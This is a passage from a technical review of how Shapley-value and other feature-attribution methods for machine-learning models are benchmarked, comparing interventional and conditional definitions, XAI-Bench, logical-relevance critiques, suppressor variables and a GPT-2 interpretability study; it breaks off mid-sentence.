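The axioms take $v$ as given, so they don't determine how to fill in an applicant's unknown features. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in the unknown features. For a loan model, the main options are:

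| Version | Values that replace the unknown features |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | those of one reference input, such as all zeros or all means |
| Uniform | random values from each feature's range |
| Marginal | those of a random past applicant |
| Joint-marginal | each from a different random applicant |
| Conditional | those of applicants who resemble this one in the known features |
| Counterfactual | those of real or constructed applicants with a specified output |

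The uniqueness result still holds for each value function, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they write that having so many versions makes it "meaningless". But they are right that the axioms guarantee properties of $v$, and that $f$ may not share them. For example, the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$, but a feature that the model ignores can still change $v$. *Null importance* (2026) similarly points out that each value function has its own notion of an irrelevant feature.

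Even the interventional version is ambiguous. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), it breaks the link between known and unknown features but keeps the links among the unknown ones. This is the marginal row of the table. The joint-marginal version breaks those links too. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 for half of all people. For the model $x_1 x_2$, the average output is 0.5 over real pairs of values but 0.25 over pairs whose values are drawn separately. The Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are therefore 0.25 each in the marginal version and 0.375 each in the joint-marginal version.

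They also try to restore uniqueness by stating the axioms for the model itself, given a baseline. Shapley values with a single baseline are the only scores that satisfy the four axioms, affine scale invariance and one more condition: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its score. Integrated gradients become the only solution if this last condition is replaced with the requirement that scores be proportional to the feature values whenever the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. Choosing between the two methods therefore means choosing between two plausible axioms, and both methods still need a baseline.

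### Two correct answers for one model

Suppose a model uses an applicant's income $a$ but not their rent $b$, so that $f(a, b) = a$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. The applicant has $a = b = 1$.

| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when $b$ alone is known. The interventional value function ignores the correlation and uses the average income, which is 0. The conditional one uses the average income of people with this rent, which is 0.8.

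In the interventional version, adding $a$ raises the output by 1 in either order and adding $b$ never changes it, so the Shapley values are $(1, 0)$. In the conditional version, the order matters. If $a$ comes first, it gets 1 and $b$ gets 0. If $b$ comes first, it gets 0.8 and $a$ gets the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of $(0.6, 0.4)$.

Both pairs add up to 1, and both satisfy all four axioms for their own value function. But the conditional version gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. For other applicants, the conditional values are

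$$\phi_a = a - 0.4b, \qquad \phi_b = 0.4b$$

An applicant with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1$ has an output of 0.4, and the conditional version attributes all of it to rent. Rent ranks above income whenever $a$ is between 0 and $0.8b$, which is true of about 30% of applicants.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi report that all seven features with zero coefficients in their diabetes model receive nonzero conditional scores. Chen and colleagues find the same effect in a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. Body mass index is not in the model, so its interventional value is zero. When they add body mass index to the list of features to be explained, it gets conditional credit, and the importance of the other features falls. In the loan example, income gets 1 if rent is not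 on the list and 0.6 if it is. Conditional scores therefore depend on which unused features a researcher includes in the list.

### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". The interventional scores $(1, 0)$ describe how the formula uses its inputs, while the conditional scores $(0.6, 0.4)$ describe the information each feature carries about the output, given how income and rent are related in the population.

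They test both versions on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they rank the features by Shapley value, replace up to ten of them with their means in that order, and record how far the log-odds of default fall. The interventional ranking works much better. But this result follows from algebra. Setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers the log-odds by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the feature's interventional Shapley value, so no other ranking could lower the log-odds faster.

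Conditional values do better in their other test. It uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a drug response simulated as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. The model is a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero. Ranking genes by conditional values recovers more of the 40, because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, while conditional values spread the credit across the group. This helps a biologist who wants to know which genes to test next. It doesn't show that conditional values describe the lasso better, because the test compares the ranking with the genes that generated the response, not with the genes the lasso uses. The biologist could also use an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes.

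In a fairness audit, either choice has a drawback. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values can reveal when a model depends, through proxies, on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same scores could make an auditor think the model uses the feature directly. An auditor who sees only the scores $(0.6, 0.4)$ cannot tell whether the model uses the feature directly or through proxies.

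Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the unconditional version really drops a feature. They also note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but the software approximates these with unconditional ones. This encouraged other researchers to "improve" SHAP by making it conditional, which Janzing and colleagues consider a mistake. The "true SHAP values" in a benchmark could therefore be either version.

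A third version depends on cause and effect in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the output expected if someone set a feature to its value and the effects spread to the other features. If a higher rent caused a higher income, setting $b$ to 1 would raise the expected income to 0.8, and the scores would be $(0.6, 0.4)$. If income determined rent, or if a third factor such as the city determined both, the scores would be $(1, 0)$. The name "interventional" is confusing because that version only changes the model's inputs and needs no knowledge of real-world causes.

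For a benchmark that grades explanations of a given model, the interventional version is the better default. It gives zero to features that the model ignores, and including more of these features doesn't change its scores for the others. Its main drawback is that it tests the model on combinations of values that may never occur, such as a very low income with a very high rent.

Conditional values are also hard to compute from a real dataset. When features are continuous, often no two people share a value. Selecting all applicants with exactly this rent then returns only the applicant in question, so knowing any one feature gives the final output. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets the same score, so the scores in the loan example would be $(0.5, 0.5)$. They try counting people with similar values as matches, but the scores change with how similar the values have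 to be.

### XAI-Bench

XAI-Bench avoids this problem by generating its own data. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe how it works:

1. Draw features from a known distribution, such as a multivariate normal one in which every pair has correlation $\rho$. Compute labels from a formula and train a model on the result.
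2. For each set of known features, work out the exact distribution of the unknown ones.
3. Average the model's output over this distribution to get $v(S)$.
4. Put the values for all sets into Shapley's formula.

For normally distributed features, step 2 has a closed form. If $x_2$ stands for the known features and $x_1$ for the unknown ones, the mean of the unknown features is

$$\mu^* = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12} \Sigma_{22}^{-1} (x_2 - \mu_2)$$

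where the $\Sigma$ terms are blocks of the covariance matrix. In the loan example, this gives the 0.8 for income when rent is known.

The benchmark then calculates the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and these Shapley values. The table below shows the results for a neural network trained on a sum of nonlinear terms with $\rho = 0.5$, and for decision trees trained on simulated versions of two real datasets, about wine quality and forest fires. Carmichael and Scheirer also tested SHAPR and MAPLE. L2X looks for the features that carry the most information about the output, and breakDown adds features in a single order, starting with those that have the largest effect.

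| Method | Neural network | Wine | Forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | – |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.031 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.105 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

XAI-Bench can use either version of the value function, but its main definitions are conditional, and these results seem to be too. That would explain why SHAPR, which estimates conditional values, beats SHAP, which treats features as independent. Liu and colleagues note that SHAPR was designed to outperform SHAP when features are correlated. But part of SHAP's shortfall arises because it estimates a different quantity. For example, suppose the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, all features have mean zero, and only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, at 0.8. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the exact interventional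 values are $(1, 2, 3)$ and the exact conditional values are $(1, 2.4, 2.6)$. Their correlation is 0.92, so SHAP would score 0.08 below the maximum even if it computed the interventional values exactly.

L2X may have scored near zero because it measures how informative a feature is, which has no sign, while many of the reference scores are negative. Even if it ranked the features perfectly by size, its correlation with the reference scores could be near zero. The result for breakDown is more suspicious. In an additive model with features treated as independent, a single ordering of the features is enough to compute the Shapley values. The neural network learned an additive formula, so breakDown should have done about as well as SHAP. An error in the setup, such as scores listed in the wrong order, seems more likely than a failure of the method.

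Like rank correlation and cosine distance, Pearson correlation doesn't check whether the scores add up to the right total.

XAI-Bench's four other metrics favour different methods. SHAPR is best on two of them for the neural network, but breakDown is best on another. MAPLE has the lowest error on "infidelity", at 0.019 compared with 0.050 for SHAP. This metric multiplies the scores by small random changes in the features and compares the result with the change in output. It therefore treats the scores as slopes, and MAPLE fits a local linear model.

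### A reference from retrained models

Doumard, Aligon and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2022, *A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*. They test LIME, several forms of SHAP and a newer method on 304 classification datasets from the public repository OpenML. The datasets have at most 13 features and 10,000 rows, and the models are logistic regressions, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees. They measure a method's error as the average absolute difference between its scores and those of a reference called the Complete method.

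Doumard and colleagues describe this reference as exact Shapley values, but say little about how it removes a feature. The method comes from *Explaining single predictions* (Ferrettini, Aligon and Soulé-Dupuy, 2020), which removes a feature by retraining the classifier without it. *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021), which Doumard and colleagues cite for the reference, likewise counts training in the method's running time. With 13 features, a full calculation needs a prediction for each of the 8,192 possible sets of features, and nearly every prediction comes from a different model.

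Retraining produces something close to conditional Shapley values. Suppose that every model, including the one under study, predicts the average label $y$ given the features it sees. A model that sees only the features in $S$ then predicts

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_S] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid x] \;\big|\; x_S \bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S]$$

which is the conditional value function. In the loan example, if the label is income, a model retrained on rent alone would predict $0.8b$, and the scores would again be $(0.6, 0.4)$. Real models fall short of this ideal, so the reference also includes the quirks of thousands of models that nobody wanted to explain.

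An earlier test on Fisher's iris data shows the effect. Ferrettini and colleagues train a decision tree that uses only petal length and width. They then score each feature by comparing the prediction of a model retrained on that feature alone with a prediction made from no features. For the species setosa, sepal length gets a score of 0.211, although the tree never uses it. The Complete method includes the same comparison as one term in its average.

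Doumard and colleagues find that with fewer than six features, KernelSHAP is closest to the reference and LIME is furthest from it. With more features, a method called Spearman is closer than KernelSHAP. When there are many features, TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, is also closer than KernelSHAP, but not as close as Spearman. They conclude that SHAP and LIME lack precision for individual predictions.

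The study does not support that conclusion. Spearman calculates Shapley values as the reference does, but only within groups of correlated features, and with a setting that keeps about a quarter of all groups. It therefore uses the same value function as the reference, while KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP do not. The settings also add error, because KernelSHAP had only ten background points and LIME had 100 samples per explanation, compared with 5,000 in the study by Rahnama and colleagues.

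The medical example has the same problem. In data on heart disease in 462 South African men, obesity and body fat have a correlation of 0.72. According to SHAP and LIME, higher obesity lowers the predicted risk, while the reference tends to score both features high or both low. Doumard and colleagues take this as confirmation that SHAP and LIME can't handle dependent features. But the random forest may predict a lower risk when obesity is higher, once it has accounted for body fat. If so, an interventional explanation should show this, even if it looks strange to a doctor.

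### Is it circular to grade methods against Shapley values?

A benchmark based on Shapley values can fairly test estimators of Shapley values, even if it seems bound to favour SHAP. KernelSHAP uses a sample of feature sets, while the reference uses all of them, so KernelSHAP can fail. If both use the same model output, value function and background data, any difference is estimation error or a software fault. The result shows how many samples a user needs or which estimator is more accurate for the same computing time.

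For other methods, the objection is correct. In the earlier example $2a - b$, the exact gradient would get a rank correlation of −1 with the Shapley values, although it contains no error. The same problem occurs in reverse when OpenXAI scores SHAP against gradients. Integrated gradients can also lose points, because they divide some interactions differently from Shapley values.

| Method under test | Reference | What a difference can show |
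|---|---|---|
| SHAP estimator | Exact values, same value function | Estimation error or a software fault |
| Interventional SHAP | Exact conditional values | Estimation error mixed with a difference in definition |
| LIME | Exact Shapley values | How poorly LIME would replace Shapley values for this model |
| Integrated gradients | Exact Shapley values, same baseline | Mainly a different way of dividing interactions |
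| Gradient | Exact Shapley values | The gap between slopes and contributions |

Such comparisons still have practical uses. If a team wants Shapley values but lacks the compute to calculate them, LIME's correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 in XAI-Bench help it judge whether LIME is a good enough substitute. The correlations don't show that LIME explains the model worse than SHAP does, because that would require a separate argument that Shapley values are the right quantity for the user's question.

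Recent studies that keep to one definition of the Shapley value have a more reliable ground truth. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) compares estimators with exact Shapley values. For images, it computes these values by evaluating every set of image regions. For random forests with up to 101 features, it uses an algorithm that exploits the structure of the trees. Another benchmark has 50 players, and therefore about $10^{15}$ sets, so the paper uses a separate estimate from its own method, with 200,000 evaluations, as the reference. This is reasonable, but the comparison would miss any bias that the method has both at this sample size and at the one being tested.

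Oliveira e Silva and colleagues train a network to produce Shapley values quickly and check its output against KernelSHAP run with many samples. They build a separate reference for each of their eight versions, so no version is penalised for its definition. With a baseline of zero, for example, the network finds the most important feature 90% of the time. The versions fall into families with similar rankings, and the zero-baseline version disagrees with those that draw on real data. They also test the explanations with people reviewing cases, including professional fraud analysts. No version made the reviewers more accurate than having no explanation, so this evidence doesn't favour any one version.

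*Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) compares two definitions of credit without treating either as the truth. It divides credit among 18 AI models that attempted 880 coding problems, rather than among input features. A group of models counts as solving a problem if any member does. If $k$ models can solve a problem, symmetry and completeness give each of them $1/k$ of the credit, so every model's exact Shapley value is easy to calculate. The paper's own method instead scores models by how a routing system has learned to use them. The paper calls the two sets of scores "different explanatory objects" and does not count the gap between them as an error, even though the Shapley values are exact.

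## Can exact Shapley values still mislead?

Exact Shapley values have no estimation error, but they can still mislead people who take them to measure something else. A feature can rank first even if changing it would not change the prediction, or get credit even if it is unrelated to the outcome the model predicts.

### An irrelevant feature in first place

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. For a given input, a set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature is never needed either to keep the prediction or to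 change it.

One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. The classifier outputs 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1. For the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ the output is 0, because all three are 1. It stays 0 if only $x_4$ changes, but becomes 1 if any one of the other three changes instead. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$, and $x_4$ is irrelevant.

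For the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva replace unknown features with independent coin flips. The average output then depends on how many of the first three features are known and on whether $x_4$ is known:

| Known among $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Average output, $x_4$ unknown | Average output, $x_4$ known | Change due to $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
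| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to arrive at each of these four stages, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 0.17. The four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, and the other three features are interchangeable, so each gets −0.12, which leaves the irrelevant feature, $x_4$, with the largest score. Switching between interventional and conditional Shapley values would not help, because they are the same when the features are independent, as they are here.

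A feature that determines the output can also have a Shapley value of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two binary features that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −½ when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. At $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero because fixing it before $x_2$ raises the average output by ¼ and fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the average by ¼. The irrelevant $x_2$ has a Shapley value of ¼, which is the entire difference between the model's output at $(1, 1)$ and its average output.

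Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from four up, there are classifiers for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature first. The proof does not show that such classifiers are common. For ten yes-or-no features, their lower bound guarantees that some irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least about $2^{247}$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible classifiers. They describe their bounds as "fairly loose", so the true share could be much higher.

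### Relevance is not a share of the output

The score of 0.17 is correct as a share of the output. A Shapley value compares this input with the other inputs the model could have received, and fixing $x_4 = 1$ doubles the average output over those inputs, from 3/16 to 3/8. Logical relevance depends only on what would keep or change this prediction, not on average outputs.

The example doesn't violate the dummy axiom either, because $x_4$ changes the value function in three of the four rows. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a claim from an early paper on Shapley explanations that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a score of zero. Their criticism of this wording is fair, since most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained.

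The axiom's converse also does not hold. As *Null importance* explains, a feature that scores zero may still contribute, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for $x_1$ in the two-feature model. Even without cancellation, a relevant feature can score zero, as income does in a linear loan model for an applicant with exactly average income.

An irrelevant feature with a nonzero score is more surprising, but this happens only when the model has interactions between features. Suppose instead that the model is a sum of one-feature terms and the value function fills in unknown features independently. A nonzero Shapley value then means that the feature's term differs from its average, so some other value of that feature would change the output. The feature is therefore relevant if any change in output counts as relevance.

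Gradients sometimes agree with logical relevance better than exact Shapley values do. Létoffé and colleagues also give a model with continuous features whose output near $(1, 1)$ is $x_1$, although $x_2$ matters when $x_1$ is small. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(1, 0)$, while the exact Shapley values are $(0, ½)$. But gradients only measure the effect of small changes, so they miss relevant features whose effect has saturated.

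### Repairing the value function

The conference NeurIPS rejected the refutation in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage people to read the public reviews. The critics have since extended their examples. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) covers models whose output cannot jump, which answers the objection that the problem only affects classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula and blames the value function, for which it proposes several replacements. The one that the critics have since adopted is

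$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*The Explanation Game* (2025) gives a feature credit if fixing it makes a set of features sufficient, just as a voter has power if their vote can decide the result. The new scores are $(⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0)$ for the four-feature classifier and $(1, 0)$ for the two-feature model, so irrelevant features now get zero.

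However, the new scores no longer decompose the output. They always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they could not show an applicant that late payments lowered their score while income raised it. They are also not very informative for linear models. In $2a - b$, a change in either feature changes the output, so only fixing both guarantees the same output, and each feature gets ½ for every input. Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs within a tolerance of each other as equal, but the scores then depend on the tolerance.

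Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can always score irrelevant features zero while satisfying completeness and linearity. Two classifiers with binary features $x_1$ and $x_2$ show why. Classifier A outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$, and classifier B outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Both output 0 for the input $(1, 1)$, and $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees that output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant and must score zero for both. Subtracting B from A leaves a classifier C that outputs 1 only at $(0, 0)$. By linearity, $x_2$ scores zero for C as well, and the same argument with the features swapped gives $x_1$ zero. But C outputs 0 at $(1, 1)$ and averages ¼ over the four possible inputs, so completeness requires the two scores to add up to −¼ rather than 0.

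In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues still call SHAP scores misleading, by which they mean that the scores disagree with logical relevance. The claim is true in that sense, but much narrower than it sounds. They argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Their examples justify reassessing conclusions about which features guarantee a prediction or could change it, but not conclusions about each feature's share of the output.

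Létoffé and colleagues also compare SHAP with nuSHAP, their tool for estimating the new scores, on 11 datasets. They measure how far the two rankings overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top three features. The average overlap ranges from 0.84 on Fisher's iris data to 0 on MNIST digits. They see "essentially no correlation", which is too strong given the results on iris and a few other datasets. The two tools also use different value functions, so low overlap is not evidence of an error in SHAP.

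### Axioms that conflict

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) describes further conflicts. One arises if completeness is defined without a baseline, so that the scores must add up to the output itself. Suppose a model returns 5 for every applicant. It uses no features, so the dummy axiom gives every feature a score of zero, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 5.

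They also report that simple attempts to make the dummy axiom local lead to contradictions. Suppose a feature must get zero whenever changing it alone would not affect the output for this input. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is 1, then at $(1, 1)$ neither feature can change the output alone, so both get zero. But relative to a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores must add up to 1. The gradient is similarly local, since it is zero wherever small changes have no effect. A method therefore can't reproduce all the gradient's zeros and also decompose the output.

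With a fixed baseline $x'$, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are compatible, but they leave less freedom than one might expect. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for a smooth model, any method that satisfies all three gives feature $j$ the score

$$\phi_j(x, f) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,(x_j - x'_j) + \phi_j(x, R)$$

Here $x_0$ can be any point, and $R$ is the part of $f$ that a linear approximation at $x_0$ misses. For a linear model $R$ is zero, so all such methods return $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$. These methods resemble gradient × input only if the model is close to linear, though Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that they do in general. For example, for the product $ab$ with a baseline of zero, gradient × input gives each feature twice its Shapley value.

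They keep only linearity, defining scores for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then adding these up to get the scores for other models. One natural definition leads to partial dependence, the average output with one feature held at its actual value. This avoids the contradictions, but oddly, every feature now gets a score of 5 in the model that returns 5 for everyone.

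### What one score per feature hides

Shapley values do not show how much of each score came from an interaction. For example, the models $ab$ and $1.5a + b$ both have Shapley values of $(3, 3)$ at $(2, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, but setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 6 in the first model and by 3 in the second. Gradients do not show interactions either, since $ab$ has the same gradient as $3a + 2b$ at this input.

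Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, were early critics of this loss of information. They trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and explained its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, whose estimated chance of survival was 96%. Besides LIME and SHAP, they used Break Down with two different orders of the features:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down: sex, class, age | Break Down: sex, age, class |
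|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

Second class lowers the estimate by 7 percentage points if the passenger's age is still unknown, since most second-class passengers were adults. If the passenger is already known to be a small child, second class raises the estimate by 48 points. SHAP's score of 0.24 averages over the orders in which features can be revealed, so it doesn't show that the effect of ticket class changes sign.

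Gosiewska and Biecek measure the interaction directly. For features $i$ and $j$, they take the joint effect and subtract the two separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j] + \mathbb{E}[f]$$

If sex is already known, the same calculation for age and class gives 0.55, which is the difference between either feature's two Break Down scores. Their method, iBreakDown, reports large interactions as separate items instead of dividing them between features. They also ran a large benchmark on how often additive explanations may mislead, and found that interactions often affect individual predictions.

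They also attribute the disagreement between LIME and SHAP to interactions, but the reason may simply be that LIME explained the probability of death rather than survival. That would explain why all three LIME scores have the opposite sign to SHAP's, and it would make more sense of LIME's positive score for being male.

Interactions are a good reason to report more than one number per feature. They don't make a Shapley value wrong as a reference for methods that return one score per feature, as long as everyone accepts dividing each interaction equally among the features involved.

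### Suppressor variables

A different objection concerns features that help a model but are unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose one instrument measures a quantity $y$ with a disturbance $s$, so $x_1 = y + s$, and another measures only the disturbance, so $x_2 = s$. If $s$ is independent of $y$, then $x_2$ contains no information about $y$, but the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ still uses it to remove the disturbance and return $y$ exactly. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Parts of a photograph's background can be suppressors if they show how bright the lighting is, which helps a model recognise the object.

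The gradient is $(1, -1)$, which makes the two features equally important. If $y$ and $s$ average zero, the interventional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = y + s, \qquad \phi_2 = -s$$

For $y = 1$ and $s = -2$, the input is $(-1, -2)$ and the Shapley values are $(-1, 2)$. The only feature that carries information about $y$ gets a negative score, and the unrelated feature gets twice the output. (Conditional Shapley values generally credit $x_2$ as well, because it adds information once $x_1$ is known.)

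In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues consider such credit a mistake. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target (the outcome the model should predict). In a more general version of the example, they show that the gradient, permutation importance and partial dependence fail this requirement when the noise in the two features is correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds Shapley values, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients to the methods that fail it.

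This objection applies to both gradients and Shapley values as references because both describe $f$, which subtracts $x_2$. Without $x_2$, the model would return $y + s$ and would often be badly wrong, so an explanation that gave $x_2$ zero would leave out half of the calculation. Crediting $x_2$ is a mistake only if the explanation is meant to identify features related to $y$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes influence on the model's decision from a statistical relation to the target, and argues that importance should require the relation to the target.

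A method designed for that purpose can fail to explain the model. Wilming and colleagues discuss the "pattern", which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. If $y$ has a variance of 1, the pattern in the example is $(1, 0)$, as they would want. But for the loan model that uses only income, with a correlation of 0.8 between income and rent, the pattern is $(1, 0.8)$, which gives rent a large score although the model ignores it.

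Requiring an important feature to be associated with the target is also a problem when features interact. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that variables can carry information together that none of them carries alone. For example, let $y$ be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with $y$, but together they determine it. Under a strict reading of the requirement, neither coin could be important, yet the Shapley values for a model that computes $y$ divide the credit equally between them.

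Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built an image benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, around the target-based definition. They placed simple shapes on noisy backgrounds, trained three types of classifier on the images, and counted only the shapes' pixels as important. In one version they smoothed the noise, so that background pixels became correlated with pixels in the shape and could act as suppressors. Many of the 16 attribution methods tested often did not significantly outperform random scores or simple edge detectors. Clark and colleagues concede that a model might correctly use only some of the shape's pixels, so one of their metrics does not penalise a method for leaving pixels out. But it still penalises a method for crediting background pixels, including those the model uses to cancel noise.

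*Feature salience* (2026) criticizes tests of faithfulness to the model for rewarding attribution methods that give credit to suppressors. Rewarding this is correct if the goal is to explain the model. For other goals, such as finding out whether a model relies on a misleading shortcut in its data, the paper argues that one needs to know the features' causal roles, which attribution methods do not provide.

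### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions by intervening on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs extracts 32,768 features from the model's eighth layer.

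The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Xie and Al-Moubayed used a logistic regression, with an accuracy of 76%, and a small neural network, with 74%.
2. Explain the probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, all relative to average activations, and average each feature's signed scores over many sentences.
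3. Change one feature inside GPT-2 and measure how much this shifts the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Changing a feature means either adding to its activation (steering) or setting it to zero (ablation).

The table shows the rank correlations between the averaged scores and the effects of steering, for 116 features that were active often enough. "Size" ignores signs and "direction" includes them. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

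| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Logistic regression | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

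The first three methods give identical scores for the logistic regression because its log-odds are linear. For the neural network, their rankings correlate with each other (0.42 to 0.80) far more than with the effects of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have found the features GPT-2 relies on.

The weak results for direction are less informative about SHAP. Steering adds to a feature, so the direction of its effect should be compared with a measure of sensitivity, which here is the logistic regression weight. The averaged SHAP score is that weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's mean in 2,000 evaluation sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of this difference is mostly due to chance, and even a perfect probe would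 have a correlation near zero.

SHAP may do better than the weights on effect size because Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled each steering step to the feature's usual activation. The effect therefore depends on the slope multiplied by a typical distance. SHAP scores reflect both factors, while the weights reflect only the slope.

The SHAP scores also explain a different model from the one the interventions test. They are exact for the logistic regression probe, but steering and ablation test GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the features matter to the language model itself. A low correlation could therefore mean that the probe relies on different features from GPT-2, which is another form of the blame problem.

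Scores for individual sentences avoid the problem with averaged signs. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores. The average correlation for direction was 0.144 for the logistic regression and 0.094 for the neural network. Both are low, but higher than the −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. For size, the averaged scores did better with the neural network (0.371 compared with 0.077), and the difference for the logistic regression was not significant.

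Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences, so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. They measured how well the scores told randomly chosen features apart from those whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP scored 0.792 and the probe weights 0.610. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, SHAP scored only 0.520. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The features the word had activated may also fall back to around zero, which is close to their average, so their SHAP scores in the edited sentence are small.

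## How do rankings change when each method is compared with a matching reference?

If a benchmark compares each method with a reference for the quantity that method computes, exact gradients and exact SHAP values both get perfect scores. Any errors then come from approximation, flaws in a method's rules, or a reference that describes something other than the model.

### The running example under three references

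For the model $2a - b$ at $a = 0.5$, $b = 3$, the gradient is $(2, -1)$, coefficient × value is $(1, -3)$ and the Shapley values are $(-1, -3)$. Each of these can serve as the reference for the other two. For the gradient and the Shapley values, the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) is

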